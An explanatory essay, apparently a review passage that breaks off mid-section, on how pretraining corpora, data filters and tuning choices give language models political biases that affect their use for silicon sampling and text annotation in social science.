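# Hidden Bias from Training Data and Developer Decisions in Language Models Used for Social Science

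## How language models are made and what social scientists use them for

A language model is a program that computes the probability that each word, or piece of a word, comes next in a given text. Repeating this step produces sentences, and after enough training the model can answer questions, sort documents or imitate a person filling in a survey. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers used to compute these probabilities.

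Social scientists adopted these models quickly. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, counted ten papers using generative AI at the 2023 meeting of the American Political Science Association and more than a hundred a year later. They also warn that developers often train the models on an undisclosed mix of data and tune them to "secret standards". Developers can therefore bias findings about voters or newspapers through choices they may never have published.

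### From web pages to a base model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, does publish them, so its Olmo 3 models are a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage and gives its numbers.

The first step is collecting text. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, highly repetitive pages and pages of unsuitable length, and a language detector to keep only pages with English text. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the total to 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. Filtering by language is an ordinary decision for an English-language model, but it means that anything the model can produce about public opinion in Taiwan, for example, is based mostly on what people have written about Taiwan in English.

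The next step is pretraining. The model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in the text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little training to act as an assistant.

The developer decides how much of each kind of text to include in the training data. Ai2 sorted its web pages into 24 topics, including politics, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and chose the mixture it predicted would give the best results on a set of test tasks. This mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Increasing the share of some topics necessarily reduced the share of others, and the calculation did not account for political balance. Within each topic, Ai2 then used an automatic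 quality score to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times. The examples of good text used to create that score included conversations with chatbots.

### Tuning, and the service around the model

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with answers, which it learns to imitate. Ai2 assembled about 2.3 million such examples for the smaller of its two reasoning models and generated many of the answers with other companies' models, including DeepSeek R1. The team then removed broken reasoning, mentions of other developers, and examples whose reasoning showed too many Chinese characters or "Chinese political values". This last filter required someone to decide what counted as such a value. Another developer may well use a similar filter, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

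Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better one more probable. In the classic version, people mark the better answer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the training. Ai2 used a method that trains directly on the pairs. For many pairs, it marked the answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family as better than the answer from a very small Qwen model without anyone comparing the two, reasoning that the large model is better overall.

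Because large models write longer answers, that shortcut trained the model to favor length along with quality, and Ettinger and colleagues had to cap the difference at 100 tokens in the conversational pairs for the chat version. The model could pick up a political trait in the same way, and that would be much harder to measure than length. After a last round of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a checking program or another model scores well, the team picked the final chat version partly by what it calls a "vibe test", which meant trying the candidates and judging their answers by eye.

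*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists components that the provider of a chat service may add to the tuned model: web search, memory of past conversations, filters that block or alter the output, and a system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider puts before the user's words. The wording of the system prompt is another decision the provider makes, and most providers of chat services do not publish the text. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answers considerably, so an unseen line asking for balance on contested subjects could shift the answers to a whole questionnaire.

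### What an outsider can see

How much of this history a researcher can inspect depends on how the developer releases the model.

| What the researcher gets | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The probability of every possible next word | No; a few at most | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed copy to keep | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model without the provider's prompt and filters | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
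| The training text | No | No | Yes |

The second row matters for survey work. If a model puts 55% on "agree" and 45% on "disagree" and is set to return its most likely answer, it will print "agree" every time, and readers can't tell from the printed text how close the two probabilities were.

Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name GPT-OSS. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that the accompanying document describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Such a model is still a black box in the sense that matters to social scientists, who can see its answers but not all of what shaped them.

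Open-data models are rarer. Besides Olmo, they include Apertus, from a Swiss national initiative, and Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI. The newest are five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (individual weights), which Ai2 announced in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. They are small enough to study on modest equipment. Open data can still include text written by closed models. One of the later training sets for Olmo 3 contains 5.9 billion tokens of quiz questions, which the team made by having GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, rewrite Reddit threads. Anyone can read those questions, but outsiders can't examine the training that shaped their wording.

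### Standing in for respondents and for coders

What follows deals mainly with two research uses. In silicon sampling, a researcher describes a person to the model, by age, region, party or earlier answers, and records the model's reply to a survey question in place of that person's. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave three open-weight models each respondent's answers to some questions from a 2024 Taiwanese election survey and had the models predict the answers to others. They were right on 52% of the unseen items, within six percentage points of a conventional statistical model trained on the same population. Accuracy ranged from 67% on partisan attitudes to 23% on sovereignty, arguably the most important issue in Taiwanese politics.

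In annotation, a language model does the work of a student assistant, reading texts and assigning them to categories. For example, to test whether Conservative manifestos in Britain express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, a researcher writes the category definitions into a prompt, runs the manifestos through the model, and uses the resulting labels in a regression that compares the parties. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Large Language Model Hacking*, which repeats 37 published labelling tasks. They also reviewed 93 papers on annotation with language models and found that over 80% used OpenAI's GPT family, so evidence about annotation typically comes from models that are mostly closed.

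Other studies examine the model itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open-weight base models with their tuned versions and, for the Olmo and Apertus models, tracks the change through each stage of post-training. Michaelov and colleagues otherwise advise against closed models, but accept them for research on how AI products affect people, since these are the products people use. The purpose of a study determines how to treat a bias. A chatbot's left lean is a finding in a study of chatbots, but a source of error when researchers use the chatbot to count hostile posts.

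### Three things called bias

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and a test for one of them can miss the others.

One is error against a known truth. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports a test on tweets about abortion. Human coders had marked 67.5% of them as opposed, but one open-weight model, Zephyr, put the share at 27.9%, and two others put it at 43.9%. All three labeled opposed tweets as neutral. The human labels treated as truth in such tests also contain errors, but Zephyr's gap of almost 40 points is far too large to blame on careless coders.

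Political slant is a consistent tilt towards one side. Measuring it requires a reference point, because questions such as whether taxes should rise have no correct answer. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) uses the average human answer as that reference point. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was mostly liberal, while the other models had no consistent slant. The paper acknowledges that a model prone to answering "no" will look biased against whatever a question proposes, even if the habit has nothing to do with politics.

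Error rates can also differ between groups, which in annotation is usually called differential error. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* cites work by Tan and colleagues on simulated Singaporeans, in which answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

An invented example shows how a model can make errors with or without slant and inequality between groups. The model labels 200 posts as hostile or not, 100 by supporters of each of two parties, and 40 in each hundred are hostile. If its only mistakes are missing ten hostile posts from each party, it labels 90% of the posts correctly and finds 30 hostile posts per party. These errors involve no slant and affect both groups equally. If it instead misses 20 from one party and none from the other, its accuracy is still 90% and it still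 finds 60 hostile posts in total, but one party's supporters appear twice as hostile as the other's. A researcher who checked only the accuracy score would publish a difference between the parties that does not exist.

### Valid, replicable, robust

Stoltz and colleagues define validity as how well a metric measures what the researcher wants it to measure, so it depends on the researcher's purpose. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether simulated people's full sets of answers cover the range found among real respondents. Under the main settings, every model did worse than a crude baseline that draws the answer to each question independently, and the usual question-by-question checks did not detect this failure. Such a sample might be adequate for estimating a single percentage, but it would be a poor guide to which opinions the same person tends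 to hold together.

The other two terms are replicability and robustness. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call a result replicable when the same data, code and model produce it again, and robust when the same data produce a similar result under a different reasonable model, version or prompt. (They use "reproducibility" for the same model applied to new data, though some disciplines swap "replicability" and "reproducibility".) Language models make replication harder because two runs of the same prompt can differ. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore recommend that researchers repeat the run many times and compare distributions of results instead of single figures. Results from a closed model may also become impossible to replicate because the provider can change or withdraw the model.

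Neither property makes a measure valid. A perfectly stable measure, they note, can still be systematically biased, and the abortion tweets are an example. The shift towards neutral appeared in all three models and under all four prompts, and the best combination of model and prompt still found only 53.9% opposed. A researcher who took agreement among the models as confirmation would have been wrong.

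### A visible bias with an invisible cause

The shift is easy to see when those labels are compared with the human coding, but it is much harder to explain. Tuning may have made the models cautious about abortion, in which case the same softening should appear in labels for texts about guns and immigration but not in labels for film reviews. The models may instead handle short, sarcastic posts badly, in which case similar errors should appear in such posts on any subject. The category definitions in the prompt could also be the cause. All three explanations fit the same percentages, but each implies errors in different places, so a researcher who cannot distinguish between them does not know which labels to distrust in the next project.

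Argyle and colleagues sort failures in a similar way, by whether the task is beyond any model, the task is beyond the model used, tuning distorted the output, or the prompt was poor. They acknowledge that the root cause is often unclear. With a closed model, outsiders also cannot separate what the language model does from what the system prompt and filters do. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions several studies that trace political tendencies to pretraining text and tuning, but it treats a measured ideology as a product of the particular exchange rather than a fixed property of the model. Measuring a model's slant with a questionnaire beforehand may therefore tell researchers little about how it will label tweets.

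Open training data can help researchers find the source of a model's unwanted behaviour. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had used Ai2's published tuning data to trace such behaviour to individual training examples and then test targeted fixes. Researchers who find the same behaviour in a closed model can't trace it this way because they don't have access to the training examples.

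## Tracing a bias to the training text

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text the way its corpus does. If most Polish pages containing the words "a woman who has an abortion is" go on to condemn her, training makes condemnation more probable after those words. The developer may not share this opinion or even know it is there.

Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, tried this very sentence on two OpenAI models. They collected 500 completions in each of three languages, and coders marked each one as liberal or not. GPT-3.5 gave 109 liberal completions in Polish, 129 in English and 147 in Swedish, the same order as public support for abortion in Poland, the United States and Sweden. With GPT-4 the counts rose to 161 in Polish and 213 in Swedish, so the gap survived a change of model. In English the count jumped to 448, which probably owes more to tuning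 than to new training text. (The paper also gives modelled probabilities, but these run far above the counts: 0.434 for GPT-3.5 in Polish, where 109 out of 500 is 0.218.)

The comparison works because almost all Polish text comes from Poland and almost all Swedish text from Sweden, so national opinion can serve as a proxy for a training corpus that outsiders cannot read. The comparison also needs equivalent prompts in every language, which are difficult to write. For example, the Swedish opening ends with an extra word, "det" ("it"), that the openings in the other two languages lack.

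In a second test, Walker and Timoneda had the models place 377 tweets by members of the US Congress, translated into Swedish and Polish, on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. They estimate that GPT-4 chose a left-wing label with probability 0.715 in Swedish and 0.380 in Polish. This gap matters to anyone who codes texts in several languages, because the same tweet can be labeled left-wing in one language and not in another. However, the test can't show whether the gap comes from the training corpora or the prompts. The Swedish prompt listed the categories starting from the extreme left and the Polish prompt started from the extreme right, and the order of the options can affect a model's choice.

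### How a corpus gets its politics

A training corpus starts with the text a crawler can reach. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, point out that state-owned news outlets often leave their articles free to read because they do not face the financial pressure that has weakened independent newspapers. Meanwhile, papers such as the New York Times are suing to keep AI companies from using their articles without payment. Government text would then take up more of the corpus because it is more available. Waight and colleagues consider this a likely cause but did not measure how much text paywalls keep out. Censorship adds to the effect by removing critical pages before a crawler can collect them.

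Filters then change the mix again. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked up the web addresses of the political documents in Dolma and Dolmino, two corpora for Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Ai2 did 90% of the pretraining computation on Dolma and the rest on Dolmino, which it had filtered more strictly for quality. The table covers only the 25 most common sources in each corpus.

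| Share of political documents from | Dolma | Dolmino |
|---|---|---|
| Major news outlets, left-leaning documents | 11% | 14% |
| Major news outlets, right-leaning documents | 7% | 1% |
| Blogs, left-leaning documents | 12% | 7% |
| Blogs, right-leaning documents | 17% | 21% |

The Guardian and HuffPost were the main left-leaning sources in both corpora. On the right, Dolma included some text from National Review and the Telegraph, but Dolmino's right-leaning text came almost entirely from blogs and similar sites. Among these, two fundamentalist Christian resources, the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, ranked above the conservative site Townhall. Dolmino also draws on sources that Dolma lacks, so the filter may not explain the whole change. Still, a quality filter with no political purpose may leave the right represented mostly by blogs and creationist sites while the left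 is still represented by newspapers. A model trained on such text might give a simulated conservative respondent the opinions of a blogger, even if the corpus held equal numbers of documents from each side.

### Counting left and right

The numbers are not equal either, according to Ceron and colleagues. They examined the training data of the Olmo models and two other corpora: RefinedWeb, used to train Falcon 2, and the Pile, used to train Pythia.

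No one can label every document in such a corpus, so they drew random samples, mostly of 200,000 documents. They used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. The program keeps the first 200,000 documents, then lets each later one replace a randomly chosen document in the sample, with a probability that shrinks as more documents are read. Every document has the same chance of selection. Two draws from Dolma, one of 100,000 documents and one of 200,000, gave nearly identical results (4.1% and 4.3% left-leaning, 1.5% and 1.6% right-leaning), so chance in the sampling hardly affects the estimates.

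A language model then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covers both centrist editorials and non-political text such as recipes. The prompt defines left and right in American terms, as a bias towards Democratic or Republican viewpoints.

| Training text | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
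| The Pile (Pythia) | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| Dolma (Olmo 2) | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino (Olmo 2) | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Instruction data (Olmo 2) | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference data (Olmo 2) | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

The latest version of the study replaces Olmo 2 with Olmo 3, which shows a somewhat smaller skew, and moves the Olmo 2 results to an appendix. The four pretraining corpora have between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The ratio is 6.29 in Olmo 3's instruction data and 4.47 in its preference data. Political documents make up 5.4% of the pretraining text on average and 2.46% of the tuning text. Citations of the study should specify the version, because the earlier one gives a ratio as high as 12.

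### Could the classifier have produced the skew?

All these ratios depend on the classifier, and its mistakes were lopsided. In the earlier version, Ceron and colleagues used only Llama 3.1 70B and tested it on US news articles that people had already labelled. It marked 14.1% of the neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. That ratio, 2.6 to 1, is about the same as the one the study reports for the pretraining corpora.

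Classification errors alone could produce counts close to the study's. If a sample contained 55,500 neutral news articles and no slanted documents, the classifier would, at those error rates, label about 7,830 documents as left-leaning and 3,050 as right-leaning. The study reports 7,807 and 3,060 for the Pile.

The Pile is unlikely to look like that, since neutral news would have to make up more than a quarter of the sample. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents from six datasets by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic, and only 658 documents fell under government and elections. The classifier presumably makes fewer mistakes on Python than on news. But only about 5% of documents receive a political label, so wrongly marking fewer than 3% of the neutral ones would be enough to make half of those labels false.

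The objection therefore makes it unclear how much of the measured skew in the pretraining corpora is real. It is weaker against the result for tuning data, where the same classifier found 6 to 12 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. That is far more than its known errors would produce, though its errors on chatbot conversations may differ from those on news. The objection does not apply to the models' answers to political questions, which Ceron and colleagues measured separately.

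The latest version addresses part of the objection. It uses two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and counts a document as political if either model labels it so. If one labels it left and the other right, Gemma's label is used. On the news articles, Qwen wrongly marked 10.3% of the neutral ones as political and Gemma 9.0%, so the combined error rate must be between 10.3% and 19.3%, compared with 19.6% for the old classifier. Each model missed about half of the left-leaning articles but only about 30% of the right-leaning ones, which would hide the reported left skew rather than create it.

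Nobody has yet measured how the errors on neutral web pages split between left and right. Ceron and colleagues built a test set from web documents but left out neutral ones, because they could not be sure that a page without a stance on their chosen issues was free of ideology. The prompt may cause some of these errors, since it lists "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language, although that is the tax's legal name in the United States.

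Another check determines political leaning from the web addresses of 94 US news outlets rather than from the classifier. Between 80% and 86% of the matching documents came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left, and the check covers only documents that the classifier had already marked left or right.

The latest version also gives exactly the same counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile as the version before it. Two different classifiers would be very unlikely to produce identical counts, so these labels probably still come from the old one. Researchers could test the labels directly, with little effort, by having people read a few hundred of the web pages marked left and right and count how many deserve the label.

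### Do the answers follow the corpus?

To link the text to the models, Ceron and colleagues chose eight policy issues, such as a larger welfare state, environmental protection and limits on migration. They measured how far the documents in each corpus supported or opposed each policy, and asked the models about the same issues. Then they calculated the correlation between the two sets of eight scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together in a straight line.

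The average over seven model-dataset pairs was 0.88, with values ranging from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after instruction tuning. Pythia gave so many unusable answers that its true value could lie between -0.09 and 0.93. Ceron and colleagues cite a similar result by Xu and colleagues, who compared models with training text on 32 US Supreme Court cases.

These high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. There are only eight data points, and most are either left-wing policies that both the documents and the models support or right-wing policies that both oppose. Almost any left-leaning model would correlate well with almost any left-leaning corpus.

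The corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its own corpus, and these two figures imply a correlation of at least 0.83 with the Pile, which its developers did not use. The method therefore cannot show whether a model got its stances from its own training data or from something all these models have in common. Ceron and colleagues say that the link is associative and that changing the data might not change the model in proportion.

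The similarity between corpora also weakens robustness checks that use a second developer's model. If both developers trained on much the same web pages, the two models can agree because they share a bias. A second model is more informative on issues where the corpora differ in how strongly they lean, especially free-market economic policy and openness in foreign policy.

Ceron and colleagues also compared base models with tuned ones, which they could do only for Olmo. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the tuned versions, though more weakly and with no clear stance on two of the eight issues. Base models follow questionnaires poorly, so the test may explain some of that weakness. Stances were significantly stronger in the instruction data than in the pretraining text on five issues, and in the preference data on three. Most likely, pretraining set the direction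 for this model and tuning strengthened it, but one model family is not enough to settle the question, and other studies find slant that arises in tuning.

### Following Chinese state media into closed models

Researchers have to change the training text to show that it causes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues did this in the third of six studies, most of them about China. The Chinese state scripts some newspaper articles word for word, so researchers can recognise that text elsewhere.

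In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for that text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. They had 530,694 articles that newspapers had printed from government scripts and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved news. They compared these with 189 million Chinese-language documents. They scored the overlap in five-word sequences from 0 to 1 and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Of the pairs just above that threshold, one human reader judged 86% to involve copying and another judged 95%.

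About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The same method matched only 0.13% of documents to Chinese Wikipedia. The share rose as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, but stayed near the average for football and the weather. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching text. The study cannot establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained on any of this text.

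For that, the second study used memorisation. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially passages that occur many times, so a model that completes a distinctive phrase has probably seen it. Waight and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state texts and about as many typical of the rest of CulturaX.
2. They gave each model the first ten words, on the setting that returns the most probable continuation.
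3. They counted the characters they would have to change to turn the model's answer into the real ending, and divided by the length of the longer of the two. A result below 0.4 counted as memorised.

Five OpenAI and Anthropic models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for the ordinary phrases. The ordinary phrases are a needed comparison because every language has stock expressions that a model can finish without having read a particular document. Waight and colleagues also estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. In a harder test with three-sentence passages from widely reprinted articles, the models reproduced 37 different passages. Some of these are from Xi Jinping's condolence telegrams, which hardly vary in wording, so a model might complete one without having read it.

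Researchers can use the same test to check whether a closed model was trained on a particular newspaper or set of manifestos, but a failure to complete the text is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised 1% of its training data in a form that a prompt could extract. Models also refuse some requests on the grounds that the text is sensitive or protected by copyright. Even when a model completes a phrase, the result does not show which source the phrase came from, how much similar text was in the training data, or whether the text influenced the model's opinions.

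### Adding the text and watching the answers

In 2023, Feng, Park and colleagues had already traced political bias from training data to finished applications in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Ceron and colleagues list that paper among several that found developers can shift a model's leaning slightly.

In their third study, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model trained on very little Chinese text, using one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or general web text. They then gave every version the same instruction tuning in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the government.

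After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. A version trained further on 64,000 documents of general web text also answered yes, but one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect was largest for questions in Chinese and spread most to Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text.

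This is the only one of the six studies that changes the training text, so it provides most of the causal evidence. The unscripted news is a good control because it is also state-controlled and covers similar events, and the scripted articles had a larger effect. General web text also raised favourability somewhat, though, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The model was also trained on the articles last, in one concentrated block, and later text tends to affect the weights more than earlier text. Commercial developers instead mix such articles into trillions of other words. The experiment shows that scripted articles can bias a model, but the effect in a commercial model could be much smaller.

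### The same question in two languages

If state text shapes commercial models too, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translating the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, chose the answer more favourable to China. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the difference is not explained by GPT-3.5 being more positive in Chinese generally.

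With a language model as judge, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

Another possible explanation is that people in China write more warmly about their country than foreigners do, with or without instructions from the state. The results for Russia and North Korea make national pride alone a less convincing explanation, but public opinion could favour China's allies as well. A developer could also have tuned the model differently in the two languages. The fifth study repeated the comparison with 822 questions that real users had put to ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on questions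 written by the researchers, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether China is a special case. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, and put about 134 questions per country to four models, in both that language and English. The lower a country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government relative to the English answers. In the freest countries, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more critical in the local one. The pattern disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead, and mostly held when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese rather than English.

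But countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in many other ways. Their languages may have less text online, their governments may be more popular, and developers may have put less work into tuning models in those languages. A free press also tends to print more bad news, so some of the gap may come from critical coverage in free countries rather than propaganda elsewhere. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media control is the explanation that best fits all six. They have also published online a rerun of three of the studies using newer models.

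That conclusion about direction is reasonable, but it is much less informative about size, because no one outside the companies can retrain GPT-4o without the state articles and measure the difference. A researcher who works across languages can repeat the fourth study on a small scale by giving the model the same texts or questions in each language and comparing the results. A gap would show that language affects the measurement, whatever the cause.

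Bias can also come from the developer's tuning. Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese developer, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the more pro-China answer on 99% of the questions. Its corpus may contain more state media, or its developer may have tuned it to answer that way, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

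## Tracing a bias to tuning decisions

A base model and the tuned model built from it have the same pretraining text. If they answer political questions differently, the likely cause is something the developer did after pretraining, provided the test works equally well on both. The example answers and preference judgements used in tuning can both have a political lean that nobody at the company chose.

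### What example answers do

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tuned the same base models on two popular public sets of example answers. They then asked each version 550 questions on contested subjects, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o sort the replies into support, neutral and oppose. (Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.)

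One set, WildChat, contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. Training on it raised a small Llama 3 model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. The other set, Alpaca, contains machine-written tasks and answers. Training on it barely changed neutrality (+0.01) and raised support for immigration by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, training on these conversations passed OpenAI's caution on to a model made by Meta.

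Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the mix of opinions in the tuning data. In one comparison, they took 200 US survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They tuned three base models on reworded versions, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On the original questions, the models gave more lopsided answers than the mix they were trained on. For example, a model tuned on 60% Democratic answers would typically side with Democrats more than 60% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of this amplification. On questions the training had not covered, the answers moved in the same direction but less far.

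A partisan lean can also be hard to remove, depending on the training method. A second round of imitation training on a roughly balanced mix of data brought even the most one-sided models back to balance. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs, barely changed them unless the new data clearly favoured the other party. Adding balanced preference data at the end of training may therefore have little effect.

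Liu and colleagues also trained new models on the answers of models that already had a lean. The lean carried over even when none of those answers responded to explicit opinion questions. A filter that looks for political content, such as the one Ai2 applied to its example answers, could miss such a lean. The experiments used small models, and the first training step used only opinion answers, so the effect may be weaker in a commercial model.

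### How a slight lean among raters becomes a score

Developers often recruit raters for preference tuning through a contractor. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on post-training, explains that the developer and contractor agree on detailed instructions for the raters, which outsiders normally never see. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them. The rating scale also affects the data. Raters for an early Claude model used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, so they had to choose one answer even when they found two equally good. Developers then usually reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which gives a faint preference the same weight as a strong one.

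The instructions can change with the political climate. MobileSyrup (2025) relays a Politico report that a subcontractor working on Apple's models had one set of guidelines for 2024 and another from shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. The newer set reportedly called for more care with diversity programmes, elections and vaccines. Apple disputes the account, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*.

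A reward model turns the raters' choices into scores. The usual formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it is one half when they are equal.

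Suppose 100 raters compare a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer of equal quality, and 55 choose the left-leaning one. Ten raters who always pick the left-leaning answer would produce this result if the other 90 split evenly. The formula fits these choices when the left-leaning answer scores higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

The developer then tunes the model to produce answers with high scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this training approximates. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly the scores may pull the model away from its starting point. For a model that began at 50% for each answer, the difference of 0.20 has these effects:

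| β | Odds of the left-leaning answer | Its share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Even if a developer chooses β for reasons unrelated to politics, that choice can turn a 55–45 split among raters into an 88–12 split in the answers. The result also depends on the model's answers before tuning. A model that already gave the left-leaning answer 60% of the time would reach 80% with β at 5.

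The two answers in the example differ in their politics, but Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets mostly take the same stance. This leaves the model little to learn from the comparison. They conclude that this stage rarely changes the values set by the example answers, but their figures are less uniform. One method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

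Researchers can find out which training stage produced a bias in a given model if the developer publishes the intermediate versions, as Ai2 does for Olmo 3. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) applies the same test after each stage to trace a non-political tendency to favour the harmless option. In the largest chat version, this tendency stayed flat through instruction tuning and jumped at the preference stage. The reasoning version went through the same stages without this jump. Its preference pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the chat version's pairs compared conversational replies. The same procedure would work for a political questionnaire or a labelling task.

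### Models from different countries

Most developers publish no intermediate versions of their models, so researchers have compared finished models instead. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. The prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a name, which resembles ordinary use more closely than a questionnaire does. In a new conversation, the same model then read the description and rated its writer's opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. Buyl and colleagues also tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, to average the ratings by position.

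Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Compared with American models asked in English, Chinese models asked in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders higher and Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists lower. This comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

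Differences between models from the same country are more informative, because the language is the same. In English, Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive positions, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than Baidu's model to figures who support the United States and Europe. Developers' choices of corpus or tuning must therefore account for some of the variation.

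The evidence does not fully support the title. Buyl and colleagues did not measure any creator's ideology, and they say they did not try to identify causes. Their results for American models also only partly match the companies' reputations, since the models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out close to xAI's. Each model rated its own descriptions, so a difference between two models could come from how they describe people or from how they use the rating scale. The models date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but the method is still useful.

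### Seven models before and after tuning

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of tuning by testing the base and tuned versions of seven open-weight models. Four came from Chinese developers, two from American developers and one from Mistral in France.

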